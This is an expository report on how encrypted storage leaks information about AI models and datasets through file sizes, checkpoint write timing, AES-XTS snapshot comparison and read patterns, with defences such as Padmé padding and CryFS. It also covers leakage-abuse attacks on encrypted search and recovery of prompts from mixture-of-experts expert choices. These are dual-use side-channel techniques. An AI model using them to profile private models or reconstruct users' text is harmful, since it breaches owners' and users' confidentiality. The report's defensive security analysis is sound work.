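A developer can remove most of this detail by joining the shards before encrypting them. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor*, on Hugging Face, is a copy of a 70.6-billion-parameter model whose uploader merged all the shards into one file for convenience. An encrypted copy of that file would reveal the total size but not the cycle or the length of the vocabulary table.

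### Matching a fine-tune to its base model

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's parameters but not the number of them. A Hugging Face change log shows that when a user replaced the weights of a small model, the file's digest changed completely but its length stayed at 2,200,119,664 bytes. A hospital that privately fine-tunes an open model therefore ends up with files the same length as the public ones. The storage operator can identify the base model by comparing those lengths with a list of public models.

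It is best to compare total sizes, because how a model is split into files depends on who saved it. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B has 37 shards, the first of which is 3.76 GB (Hugging Face, *Qwen2.5-72B / model-00001-of-00037.safetensors*). Another copy has 31 shards, and its 24th is 4.78 GB (Hugging Face, *Qwen2.5-72B / model-00024-of-00031.safetensors*), the same to three significant figures as the 24th shard of the Qwen fine-tune above. An operator who finds no match at first can save each public model again with common software and compare the new file sizes.

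A match of this kind identifies a family of models. Qwen2.5-72B has the same dimensions as the earlier version that the fine-tune started from. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models are also hard to tell apart by size. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Files* and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* list the same rounded length for each of the first fourteen shards, although Meta released the models months apart. Every full fine-tune of either model would look the same too. The operator would learn roughly which model the hospital started from, but would not learn what the hospital trained it on.

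Small changes to a model's structure are visible in its total size. If a developer adds one word fragment to the example model's vocabulary, both vocabulary tables gain a row of 8,192 numbers, and the total grows by 32,768 bytes. An operator who found a model 327,680 bytes larger than the public one could guess that the owner had added ten word fragments.

Some developers save only the changes from fine-tuning, in a small file called an adapter, and leave the base model unchanged. An adapter's length is roughly proportional to its rank, a setting that controls how much the fine-tuning can alter. For the example model, an adapter of rank 16 on the query and value tables of every layer would hold 32,768,000 parameters, or 65.5 MB at two bytes each. Using an adapter hides nothing about the base model if the owner stores both in the same place.

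### Recognising a dataset

A dataset often consists of thousands of files, and their lengths together can identify it. *CryFS* (Messmer, 2015), a thesis on an encrypted file system of that name, describes this problem in EncFS, an older program that encrypts each file separately. An attacker could easily tell a music collection, with about twenty 3 MB files in each folder, from a folder of documents. The attacker could also easily check for a known set of files, such as the contents of a software CD.

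Even a single file's length is often distinctive. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 83 percent of 56,517 software packages for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, had a size that no other package shared. Sizes were also unique for 87 percent of 191,250 YouTube videos, counting each picture quality as a separate file. The share was 45 percent for files in ten co-workers' home folders and 68 percent for a sample of websites, measured by the total size of everything a page loads.

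These percentages apply when the attacker already has the full list of candidates, which is a reasonable assumption for public training data. If a published dataset has 1,000 compressed archives whose lengths are spread evenly over a range of a million bytes, an unrelated collection of 1,000 similar files has about one chance in a thousand of containing a file exactly as long as a given archive, and about one in 10³⁰ of matching ten given archives. Real lengths aren't perfectly independent, but a handful of matches would be enough to identify the dataset. The operator could also recognise a dataset that the developer had mixed with others or used only in part, because each remaining file would still match.

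Processing the data removes this fingerprint. A developer who converts the text to tokens and stores them in 4 GB shards would turn the 60 TB dataset into 15,000 files of equal size, and the operator could see only the total. If the tokenizer was public, the operator could run it on a suspected dataset and compare totals, but any filtering or mixing would spoil the comparison. Developers often keep the original downloads, however, and those reveal more.

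### Three ways to pad

Padding hides a file's length by rounding it up. Nikitin and colleagues compare three rules, using L for the true length in bytes. They measure a rule's leakage as the base-2 logarithm, rounded up, of the number of different padded lengths it can produce, which is the number of bits needed to tell those lengths apart. A rule that padded every file to the same length would leak zero bits.

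The simplest rule rounds up to a multiple of a fixed block size b:

padded length = b × ⌈L ÷ b⌉

Padding each file to a multiple of b bytes adds at most b − 1 bytes, but no value of b suits files of very different sizes. Nikitin and colleagues point out that 1 MB blocks would make a 512-byte message about 2,000 times larger, while a 700 MB film would gain at most 1 MB and remain easy to recognise. For files up to a maximum length M, the leakage is log₂(M ÷ b) bits.

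The second rule rounds up to the next power of two:

padded length = 2^⌈log₂ L⌉

When each file is padded to the next power of two, the gaps between possible lengths grow with file size, so large files share lengths with many others. Very few lengths are possible, and the leakage grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of M, the maximum file size. But a file just over a power of two nearly doubles in size, so a 17 GB film becomes 32 GB.

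Nikitin and colleagues designed a third rule, Padmé, as a compromise. It works in three steps:

1. Find E = ⌊log₂ L⌋. This is the number of binary digits that follow the first 1 when L is written in binary.
2. Find S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1, the number of binary digits needed to write E itself.
3. Round L up until its last E − S binary digits are all zero.

A 9-byte file has a length of 1001 in binary. E is 3 and S is 2, so the last binary digit must be zero, and Padmé pads the file to 1010, or 10 bytes. The added byte is about 11 percent of the file's size, the largest proportion Padmé ever adds. For larger files, the maximum falls to about 1 ÷ (2 log₂ L). The rule resembles rounding a decimal number up to a few significant figures, except that longer files get slightly more figures.

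The table applies the definitions to files of up to 1 TiB (2⁴⁰ bytes). The counts are calculations from the rules.

| Rule | Possible lengths | Leakage | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 2⁴⁰ | 40 bits | Nothing |
| Blocks of 512 bytes | 2³¹ | 31 bits | 511 bytes |
| Padmé | 1,196 | 11 bits | 11% for tiny files, 1.6% above 4 GiB |
| Next power of two | 41 | 6 bits | Almost 100% |

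Nikitin and colleagues left out padding rules that add a random amount, because an attacker who sees many copies can cancel out the randomness. This is easy with checkpoints. If a developer padded each of a model's twelve monthly checkpoints by a random 0 to 10 percent, the smallest would on average be only 0.8 percent larger than it was before padding.

### What Padmé achieved on packages and videos

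The padding rule is one part of a file format, the Padded Uniform Random Blob or PURB. Ordinary encrypted files often begin with a readable header that names the cipher and sometimes the people who can open the file, but a PURB has none. Each recipient's copy of the key is in the first part of the file, at a position the recipient calculates from a shared secret, and random bytes fill the unused positions. A developer could use this to share a model with a hundred contractors without the storage operator learning exactly how many there were. In the researchers' tests on a laptop, creating a PURB for one recipient took 8 milliseconds, and creating one for 100 recipients with ten different sets of ciphers took 235. Those tests used 1 KB of contents, so encrypting a large model would take much longer.

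Once the header looks random, the file's length is the main thing left to observe. To test the padding, Nikitin and colleagues assumed an attacker who has every candidate file and knows the padding rule but not the key. They padded all the files in each collection and counted those whose padded length no other file shared.

| Collection | Unique before padding | Unique after Padmé | Average space added by Padmé | Average space added by powers of two |
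|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu packages | 83% | 3% | 3.12% | 43.21% |
| YouTube videos | 87% | 3% | 2.23% | 44.12% |
| Home folders | 45% | 8% | 3.64% | 44.18% |
| Websites | 68% | 6% | 3.07% | 47.12% |

Padding to multiples of 512 bytes, the size of the data cells in the anonymity network Tor, made almost no difference to how many files had a unique size. It added 14 percent to the average package and 40 percent to the average file from a home folder, because many home-folder files are tiny. Padding to powers of two gave the best protection, with every package and video sharing its padded size with at least nine others.

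Padmé's result is impressive for 3 percent more space. But a file no longer counts as unique once it shares its length with one other file, so an attacker may still be able to narrow down some of the other 97 percent of files to a few candidates. The researchers also expected the largest 5 to 10 percent of each collection to remain fairly distinctive, since there are fewer large files to share a length with. They accepted this because large files are rare and protecting them takes a lot of extra space, but in an AI developer's storage, the large files are the model weights.

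### Padding a model with 70 billion parameters

Suppose the owner of the example model packs it into one file and applies Padmé. The length, 141,107,412,992 bytes, lies between 2³⁷ and 2³⁸, so E is 37. Writing 37 in binary takes six digits, so S is 6, and the last 31 (E − S) binary digits of the padded length must be zero. The padded length is therefore a multiple of 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648 bytes, enough for about 1.07 billion two-byte parameters.

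The example model fills 65 of these steps and part of another, so Padmé rounds it up to 66. The Qwen fine-tune, which has 72.7 billion parameters, rounds up to 68, so an operator can tell the two apart as easily as before. Padding to a power of two makes them the same size, but it nearly doubles both. The last row shows a kind of fixed-size padding that adds less data, in which the owner keeps the shards and pads each one to 5 GB.

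| Rule | Example model, 141.11 GB | Qwen fine-tune, 145.41 GB | Same length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmé | 141.73 GB (+0.4%) | 146.03 GB (+0.4%) | No |
| Next power of two | 274.88 GB (+95%) | 274.88 GB (+89%) | Yes |
| Every shard padded to 5 GB | 150 GB (+6.3%) | 155 GB (+6.6%) | No |

Even padding to a power of two reveals roughly how large a model is. An operator who sees a 274.88 GB file and guesses two bytes per parameter can infer that the model has between 68.7 and 137.4 billion parameters. A model with 68 billion parameters would be padded to 137.44 GB, which adds only 1 percent to its size but lets the operator distinguish it from the example model.

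Padmé works so well on software packages because the secret there is which package someone downloaded. An eavesdropper can learn that it was about 2 MB without identifying it, as long as many packages are about that size. Padmé allows only 620 lengths up to 1 GiB, so 56,517 packages of that size or less would average about ninety per length. A private model isn't hidden among many others of similar size, and its owner usually wants to hide whether it has 70 billion parameters or 700 billion. Padmé by design keeps the length accurate to within 1.6 percent, which would give a rival a very useful estimate.

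Thousands of fine-tunes may share one open base model, and the full-sized ones all have nearly the same length even without padding. Padding therefore can't add much to the number of models a given file could be. It can make the base harder to identify, since several public models might round to the same length, but so many fine-tunes use a few popular bases that the operator's first guess would often be right.

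Padding can protect the architecture with little overhead, provided that the owner merges the shards first. With one file rounded up to 66 steps, the operator can no longer isolate the vocabulary table, count layers or notice ten added word fragments. Padding the shards one by one is much less effective. Under Padmé, the four-file cycle in the Qwen fine-tune would become one larger file followed by three equal ones, still repeated six times. Similarly, according to Nikitin and colleagues, studies of website traffic over Tor repeatedly found that a site's total size helps an attacker more than any other feature, so padding its separate parts is not enough.

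An owner could also pad a model to a misleading length. Adding 4.3 GB to the example model, about 3 percent, would make it exactly as long as the weights of Qwen2-72B. This might fool an operator who checks lengths against a public list, but it would still reveal the rough size. To hide that, the owner would have to pad every model to the same length. A length of 1 TB would make all models with two-byte parameters look the same, up to 500 billion parameters, but would add about six times the example model's size.

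### Stores made of equal blocks

Another way to hide file sizes is to stop storing files separately. CryFS, the free program that grew out of Messmer's thesis, cuts everything into blocks of the same size, typically 32 KB, then encrypts each block and stores it under a random name. Blocks that hold pieces of files look the same as blocks that hold folder listings or the links that join the pieces, so the storage operator cannot tell how many files there are, how large any of them is or which folder it belongs to.

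For a dataset, this is a real improvement over encrypting each file. The thousand distinctive lengths disappear, and only their sum remains. (The blocks need to be equal. Some backup programs cut files at points that depend on the contents, and the lengths of those pieces can identify a file again.)

The operator can still see the total size of the file system. According to CryFS, this is the only thing its security proof does not cover. The proof shows that an attacker cannot tell which of two sets of files the owner stored if both need the same number of blocks, but it does not cover sets that need different numbers. If a developer stores only the example model in a new CryFS folder, the operator can count about 4.3 million blocks and multiply by the block size to get 141 GB. The operator can then calculate the parameter count as before, with an error of well under 1 percent.

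Storing other data in the same folder helps hide the model from someone who sees only one copy of the folder. If the folder already holds 2 TB of documents and datasets, a thief finds about 2.14 TB of identical-looking blocks and can't tell which ones belong to the model. The other data helps much less against someone who watches the developer save the model, because the 4.3 million new blocks arrive together and their number reveals the model's size almost as clearly as if the model had its own folder. If the developer saved 1 GB of other files at the same time, the estimate would be off by only 0.7 percent.

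The developer could keep the folder's total size constant by filling it with 1 TB of dummy data beforehand and overwriting part of that with the model. But for speed, CryFS rewrites only the blocks whose contents have changed, so the operator would see about 4.3 million blocks change. The proof for later updates doesn't cover this leak, because it compares only updates that touch the same blocks. To hide the model's size from someone watching, the developer would have to rewrite the whole terabyte, about seven times as much data as the model contains.

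CryFS also suits documents better than weights. It turns thirty large files into 4.3 million small ones, each of which the storage service has to handle separately. In the designers' 2017 tests on a hard disk, CryFS read data about three times more slowly than EncFS. Larger blocks would reduce the number of files but waste more space in folders with many small files. In a folder that holds only weights and large archives, that waste would be negligible.

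## What timestamps, writes and repeated snapshots reveal

Equal-sized blocks can hide a model's size from someone who has one copy of the storage. But training software saves its progress repeatedly over weeks. An operator who watches those writes, or compares copies from different days, can learn how the run is progressing and sometimes which parts of the model are changing.

The evidence about writes comes from companies that measured systems they run or supply. None was trying to spy on a customer. Their measurements show that the signals exist, but what a hostile operator could do with them has to be inferred.

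### Write bursts during training

VAST Data supplies storage to many large training clusters but does not observe the training machines directly. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) describes 40 training runs based on the 85,000 checkpoints that reached the company's storage. Lockwood grouped the checkpoints into runs and estimated each model's size by assuming 14 bytes per parameter, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent. One run, for a model of about 800 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint every 40 minutes, and each checkpoint took 3.6 minutes to arrive.

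Lockwood's later talk, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, explains how software can find such runs automatically. The software looks for moments when write speed peaks and used space grows, groups peaks that recur at similar intervals, and joins groups less than a week apart into one job. This method found 931 training jobs on 22 clusters. Write speed and used space don't depend on what the files contain, so encryption by the customer would not have hidden these jobs. A spy might find the task harder, because Lockwood looked only at clusters already known to do training and at jobs with a single user.

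An observer can learn little about a model from the interval between its checkpoints. The median interval was 10 minutes, and model size explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The cluster a job ran on was the best predictor, explaining 16 percent, and Lockwood concludes that users seem to pick intervals arbitrarily.

A change in the checkpoint interval within one run is more informative. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, detected 523 checkpoints from spikes in the amount of data written. The median interval was 2.23 hours while the model trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, 3.32 hours at 32,000 and 1.36 hours at 100,000. In the first phase the intervals had a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes,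 so a storage operator would soon have noticed the shift to a new phase, without necessarily knowing what had changed.

Each checkpoint came to about 1,295 GB. At 14 bytes per parameter, an operator would have estimated 92.5 billion parameters, about 9 percent below the actual number.

The operator can also count the machines that send the data. In 88 percent of the 406 bursts that Lablup analysed, at least 50 machines wrote at the same time. Lablup took these measurements on the training machines, but a storage server receives the same writes over the network. The number of files is another clue. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) describes how DeepSpeed, a program for training large models, writes from many GPUs in parallel and creates hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint.

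Some runs reveal every training step, meaning every update of the weights. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. One large text model took 8.27 seconds per step and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, or about every 28 minutes. It also saved its raw outputs, called logits, after each step. Someone watching the storage could have timed the steps and counted 200 of them between checkpoints. Developers often start saving logits early in training or when they are investigating a problem, so a run that starts saving them midway could be in trouble.

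### Restarts, endings and releases

When training restarts after a failure, the machines load the last checkpoint. Startup on Lablup's cluster took a median of 31 minutes, and total read speeds reached about 230 GB/s. Reads then fell almost to zero. If an expected checkpoint doesn't arrive and a surge of reads follows, the storage operator can infer that the run failed and that the developer lost at most the work since the last checkpoint.

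The spacing of restarts may show whether a person or an automatic system restarted the job. Automatic restarts on the same cluster usually came 10 or 11 minutes after the previous attempt, while manual ones came anywhere from 0 to 430 minutes after. At ByteDance, Chen and colleagues recorded four restarts within 111 minutes while developers were debugging a job.

The end of a run is harder to recognise because it looks like a failure at first. Manual recoveries on Lablup's cluster took up to 53 hours, so a day without writes is weak evidence that a run has ended.

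Before putting a model into service, a developer usually makes a smaller copy without the optimizer's state. The operator might see a last checkpoint, then the smaller copy, then a new group of machines loading it. The smaller copy alone doesn't mean a release is coming, because some are made for testing during training. ByteDance makes one about every thousand steps, and extra ones after anomalies such as a sudden rise in the model's error, so a rival who saw an unscheduled copy could infer that training was going badly.

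A thief who copies a folder just once can recover part of this timetable if the encryption leaves file dates readable, because those dates show when the developer saved each checkpoint still in the folder.

### How AES-XTS repeats itself

Unlike the timing of writes, a comparison of two snapshots sometimes shows which weights changed, because disks are usually encrypted with AES-XTS. dm-crypt, Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault all use this method, and it is fscrypt's recommended default for file contents.

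AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. A disk sector, the smallest unit a disk reads or writes, is typically 4,096 bytes, so it contains 256 of these blocks. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, define the method with two formulas:

T = E₂(N) · αʲ

C = E₁(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original 16-byte block and C is its encrypted form. N is the sector's number, and j is the block's place within the sector, counting from zero. E₁ and E₂ are AES encryption under two different secret keys. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The calculation goes as follows:

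1. Encrypt the sector number with the second key.
2. Multiply the result by a constant, α, j times. Each multiplication shifts the bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, flips four fixed bits. The result is T, the "tweak" for that position on the disk.
3. Combine the original block with T, encrypt it with the first key, and combine the result with T again.

Because the tweak changes with position, the same data stored in two places encrypts differently, so a single snapshot doesn't reveal repeated data. But the encryption doesn't depend on the date, the neighbouring blocks or chance, so the same 16 bytes at the same position under the same keys always produce the same encrypted block. Different bytes there always produce a different block, because AES never maps two inputs to the same output under one key. Anyone who compares two snapshots can therefore see exactly which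 blocks changed.

This matters little if a thief steals a disk once and reads it normally, because a normal read returns only one version of each sector. But snapshots of cloud disks keep several versions of a sector side by side, as Harnik, Ofer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking Block Storage Encryption with Virtual Disks*. Even one stolen solid-state drive may contain old versions, because these drives write new data to a different place and erase the old data later.

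fscrypt uses the position within the file instead of the position on the disk. By default it also gives each new file its own key, derived from a random value. The repetition therefore appears only when a program overwrites an existing file.

### Comparing two snapshots of a model

A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, so the example model fills about 8.8 billion blocks. Suppose a company fine-tunes only the last four of its 80 layers, freezes the rest, and overwrites the old files in place. Those four layers hold 3.42 billion parameters, which take up 6.85 GB. By comparing snapshots from before and after, the operator would find about 95 percent of the model's blocks unchanged and all the changes near the end.

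If the file sizes match a public model, the operator can look up which tensor belongs at each position and work out which layers the company trained. The operator still can't learn the new weights or whether any particular weight rose or fell.

Weights in the trained layers don't always change either. In the two-byte format BF16, rounding usually erases an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Across five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the BF16 weights were identical after one training step.

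A block stays the same only if all eight of its weights do. If weights change independently, the chance that a block is unchanged after one step is 0.99⁸, or 92 percent. The table applies the same calculation to longer periods. Its figures for complete fine-tunes are calculated from measurements in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which also covers supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers.

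| Between the two snapshots | Weights unchanged (measured) | Blocks unchanged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of reinforcement learning | About 99% | 92% |
| Eight steps of reinforcement learning | Over 98% | Over 85% |
| A complete fine-tune by reinforcement learning | 36% to 92% | 0.03% to 51% |
| A complete supervised fine-tune | Typically 0.6% to 18.8% | Under 0.0002% |

If half the blocks in the trained layers stay the same, the developer probably used reinforcement learning. If almost all of them change, the developer could have used either method. Real changes may cluster, which would leave more blocks unchanged than the table suggests.

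A full training checkpoint mostly hides this pattern. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 1 percent of the two-byte weights changed each time the trainer sent out an update, while nearly all of the more precise four-byte copies changed. In a checkpoint with 14 bytes per parameter, only the two-byte copy would show which weights had stayed the same. The weights of frozen layers would still be unchanged in both copies.

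Even under dm-crypt, comparing two snapshots shows roughly how much data the developer saved between them. If the developer abandons a fine-tune and writes the old weights back over it, a third snapshot will match the first.

### When the comparison fails

Many training programs save each checkpoint as a new file, which usually prevents the comparison between snapshots. Under dm-crypt, a new file normally occupies different sectors and so gets different tweaks. But if the program deletes the old checkpoint first, the file system may reuse its sectors, and unchanged data can again produce the same ciphertext. Under fscrypt's default settings, the new file's location doesn't matter because each file has its own key.

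Changing the disk's encryption key also makes every block look different, provided the owner re-encrypts the data. (Changing a LUKS password normally doesn't do this, since it only replaces the protected copy of the same disk key.)

Copy-on-write storage puts changed data in a free location instead of overwriting the original. If a file system above dm-crypt does this, the new data is encrypted with different tweaks, so the provider can't usefully compare it with the original. If the cloud provider does it below the encryption, the virtual machine keeps writing to the same numbered sector, so the tweaks stay the same and the provider can compare the two versions it keeps.

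Encryption that uses a fresh random value, or nonce, for every write avoids the repetition. But if a program writes only the four trained layers, no cipher can hide that the other 95 percent of the model was untouched.

### Hiding what changed

An easy improvement is to encrypt a whole sector at once with a wide-block cipher such as Adiantum, which fscrypt can use for file contents as well as names. With 4,096-byte units, the operator can see only whether any of the 2,048 weights in a unit changed. If 1 percent of the weights change at random, practically every unit will be different, so the operator can no longer tell apart the training methods in the table, but can still see large frozen areas.

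Randomised authenticated encryption gives stronger protection. Each time the system writes a sector, it draws a new random value and adds a tag that detects tampering. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) recommends a random value of at least 16 bytes and shows that the whole sector then changes on every write, even if the data stays the same. Adding a tag without the random value wouldn't have this effect.

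Ordinary disk encryption leaves out the random value because the encrypted data and the value together wouldn't fit in the sector. Storing the value and a 16-byte tag takes 32 extra bytes per 4,096-byte sector, which adds about 1.1 GB, or 0.8 percent, to the example model. Harnik and colleagues added random values, without tags, to Ceph, a cloud storage system. Their best version slowed writes by 1 to 22 percent and reads by at most 3 percent. The Linux kernel documentation says fscrypt doesn't support authenticated encryption because of the extra space it needs, so an owner who wants authenticated encryption has to use another layer.

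To hide frozen layers, the owner must also rewrite the whole model each time. In the example above, that means writing 141 GB to save 6.85 GB of changes, about 21 times as much. At 1 GB/s, writing the full model would take less than two and a half minutes, which is tolerable for an occasional fine-tune.

### Hiding the timetable

Even if the developer rewrites all the stored data at each save, the storage operator can still see when saves happen. To hide this, the developer could write on a fixed schedule and send a dummy checkpoint of random bytes whenever no real one is ready. The dummies would need to match real checkpoints in size, number of files, how long they are kept and how many machines send them.

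Lockwood gives a formula that helps to estimate the cost:

minimum write speed = checkpoint size ÷ (interval × overlap)

Overlap is the share of time the storage spends receiving checkpoints. A full checkpoint of the example model is about 988 GB. Saving one every hour at 10 percent overlap requires bursts of 2.7 GB/s and writes 23.7 TB a day. At 100 percent overlap, the owner could send data at a steady 0.27 GB/s.

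This doesn't have to slow training, because the machines can save each checkpoint to their own memory or drives first, then copy it to shared storage in the background. But each checkpoint would take an hour to arrive, so a failure that destroyed the local copy could erase up to two hours of work. Such failures are fairly rare. Lockwood cites Meta's finding that only 5 percent of the failures in one large run involved a whole machine.

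A busy cluster would need few dummy writes. Lablup's cluster was running a 60-machine job about 96.6 percent of the time. But the write schedule would have to continue through failures, so a separate machine would need to maintain it while the training machines were down. The schedule would also have to continue after the run finished, or the last write would reveal the end date.

None of this helps much if the storage provider also rents out the GPUs, since it can see when those machines are working. A write schedule makes more sense with a supplier like VAST, which sees the storage traffic but not the training machines.

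## What the pattern of reads reveals

A finished model can sit unchanged on a disk for months, but servers still have to read it. A persistent observer can record the time, position and length of every read. What those records reveal depends mainly on how the software selects what to read next.

### Fixed reads and data-dependent reads

Most servers read a model once, when they start. A server running the example model copies all thirty shards into memory in the same order, regardless of what its users will ask. The storage operator learns when the server started and that it read 141 GB. The weights then stay in memory, so the operator sees no more weight reads until the server restarts.

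The timing of reads might interest a competitor. If servers read 2.82 TB of weights at eight every weekday morning, the company is probably starting twenty more copies of the model to meet demand.

Some programs can run a model that doesn't fit in memory by reading its layers from disk again for every word fragment they generate. The order of the reads is still fixed, but the number of passes depends on the length of the answer. If the example model read 14.1 TB this way during one reply, the reply was about 100 fragments long. Few companies would run a service like this, because each fragment would take 14 seconds at a read speed of 10 GB/s.

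The size of each burst could also show the size of each layer. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, found a similar signal in the traffic between an AI chip and its memory. They measured how much data moved at each moment while the chip ran six image-recognition models, and located 73.9 percent of the boundaries between layers. Encrypting the data and its addresses would not hide this signal. However, they studied memory traffic rather than storage reads, and a storage operator could usually learn the same things from file lengths.

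Data-dependent reads are a bigger concern. They occur when software leaves data on disk and fetches only the parts that a user's question or a developer's choice calls for. The best measurements of what such reads reveal come from encrypted search and encrypted databases.

### Attacks on encrypted search

Encrypted search lets a client search documents on a server without revealing the keyword. The client turns the keyword into a coded token, which the server uses to find the matching encrypted documents. In most efficient schemes, the server can see which documents match. A leakage-abuse attack combines such leaked information with outside knowledge to work out the keyword without breaking the cipher.

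*Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption* (Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu, 2012) started this line of research. The attacker in the paper knows roughly how often each pair of keywords appears in the same document. In a collection about baseball, for example, "New", "York" and "Yankees" often appear together, so three search tokens whose results overlap heavily probably stand for those words. The results for "New" and "York" overlap most, because those words also name a city and a state, so the remaining token must be "Yankees".

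The researchers tested the attack on 30,109 emails sent by Enron employees. With no searches known in advance, it correctly identified nearly 80 percent of 150 searches for words among the 1,500 most common keywords. As a simple defence, the researchers added false matches so that groups of keywords returned identical lists of emails. The attacker could then identify almost none of the searches it didn't already know.

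Blackstone and colleagues argue that the 80 percent figure is misleading. The tests used at most 2,500 of the collection's 77,000 keywords, and the attacker's background knowledge came from the same emails that the client had encrypted. When other researchers repeated the attack with independent emails, it recovered no searches. It worked reasonably well only if the attacker already had at least 95 percent of the client's documents.

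Blackstone and colleagues' own attacks need only 5 percent of the emails, and in some tests two of the attacks recovered about 70 percent of searches for common keywords. The better of the two recovered only about 20 percent of searches for rare keywords, even when the attacker had every email, because an observer cannot distinguish two keywords that appear only in the same email.

An attacker who can add documents can work out what a client is searching for without a copy of the client's other documents. In one of Blackstone and colleagues' attacks, which works even against oblivious RAM, the attacker chooses a search to identify and plants a document containing half of the possible keywords. If the same search later returns extra data exactly as long as the planted document, the searched keyword is in that half. The attacker then repeats the process on whichever half contains the keyword.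 With 500 keywords, this takes about nine rounds and 8 KB of planted text, provided that the client repeats the search and adds no documents in the meantime.

These attacks use only what the search scheme reveals to the server by design. In *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring*, Dimobi (2026) instead monitored the server's operating system with eBPF, a Linux tool that can log every file a program opens. On 100 Enron emails, counting the results of each search identified 77.8 percent of the keywords, but it could not distinguish four searches that each returned twelve emails. Logging the names of the opened files distinguished them and raised the share of keywords identified to 100 percent.

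Dimobi's observer had the same access as a storage operator, plus two large advantages: the encrypted files kept their original names, and the observer had an index showing which emails contained each keyword. Random file names would have prevented the observer from matching files directly to the index, but the observer could still have seen which files different searches had in common.

The strongest new defences hide nearly everything except that the client is using the database. In *Aspire*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the known attacks by the leakage they use and found none that relied only on the database's size and the timing, number and type of operations. Their system, Aspire, is designed to reveal only this information to a server that follows the protocol. On a database of about 4.2 million entries, it answered a batch of 5,461 searches in 7.53 seconds and transferred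 16.1 MB.

Nie and colleagues call the remaining metadata "non-semantic", meaning it doesn't depend on the stored contents. They accept that someone who knows a client's habits, such as looking up certain restaurants at dinner time, could still guess a search from its timing. That risk seems reasonable for customer records, but a model's owner has more to lose, because the total size nearly reveals the parameter count and the timing of reads can show when a service is growing.

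### Attacks on range searches

Databases can leak more than document collections do, because people often query them for ranges, such as all patients aged 30 to 40. *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases* (Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server can use such queries to reconstruct the hidden values without knowing anything about the records beforehand.

Suppose each record has a value between 1 and N, and users ask for every possible range equally often. The chance that a request includes a record with value x is:

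2x(N − x + 1) ÷ (N(N + 1))

If N is 100, a record with value 1 appears in about 2 percent of requests, and one with value 50 appears in about half. The observer can estimate a record's value by counting how often it comes back. Records with values 1 and 100 come back equally often, so the observer also checks which records appear together. This gives the correct order of all the values, though the whole list might be reversed.

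The attack needs about N⁴ requests, or 100 million when N is 100. A second version uses only the number of records each request returns, so hiding which records were returned doesn't prevent it. Kellaris and colleagues used both versions to reconstruct every hospital dataset they tried, although they simulated the requests when collecting them would have taken more than an hour.

The main weakness is the assumption that users choose ranges at random, which Kellaris and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. *Pump Up the Volume* (Grubbs and colleagues, 2018) describes a later attack that uses only the number of results and requires no assumptions about the data or queries, according to its abstract in the CPS-VO research bibliography.

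### Experts read from disk

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each word fragment. The choice depends on the text, so anyone who can see which experts were chosen may be able to reconstruct the text.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) measures how well this works with gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 24 layers. In each layer, the router picks four of 32 experts. The researchers recorded its choices for 100 million word fragments of web text, then trained a second model to recover the text from the choices alone. On new passages of 32 fragments each, the second model recovered 91.2 percent of the fragments exactly.

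Identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible fragments takes fewer than 18 bits of information, and the choices of experts can carry many more. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, which gives up to 15.1 bits per layer and 363 bits across all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the real total is at most 206 bits, because the router prefers some combinations.

In this experiment the attacker started with a complete and correct record of the choices. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can obtain such information from a running model, but that attacker shared the victim's processor and watched CPU caches and memory pages, or the activity counters on a GPU. The attack inferred patients' private details from health-related prompts with 99.8 percent success and reconstructed 92.8 percent of the model's responses.

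A storage operator can see much less, because an expert that is already in memory causes no disk read. Software that runs a large model on a small machine may leave some experts on disk, but it will probably keep the frequently used ones in memory, so the operator's record would have many gaps. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test how well their method works when some layers are missing.

The storage operator would also learn little from most prompts, because the model processes all of a prompt's fragments together. If the router used all 32 experts equally, the chance that a given expert was idle for a whole 32-fragment prompt would be (28 ÷ 32)³², or 1.4 percent, so the software would need nearly every expert whatever the prompt was about. Ding and colleagues' spy could still estimate how many fragments each expert handled, but a storage operator would only see the software read each expert once.

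Replies are more exposed because the model generates them one fragment at a time. If no experts were kept in memory and there were only one user, the disk reads would show exactly which four experts each layer used for each fragment. If the server handled many users' replies together, their reads would mix. The storage risk is greatest for a single user running a large model with little memory and a disk that someone else can watch.

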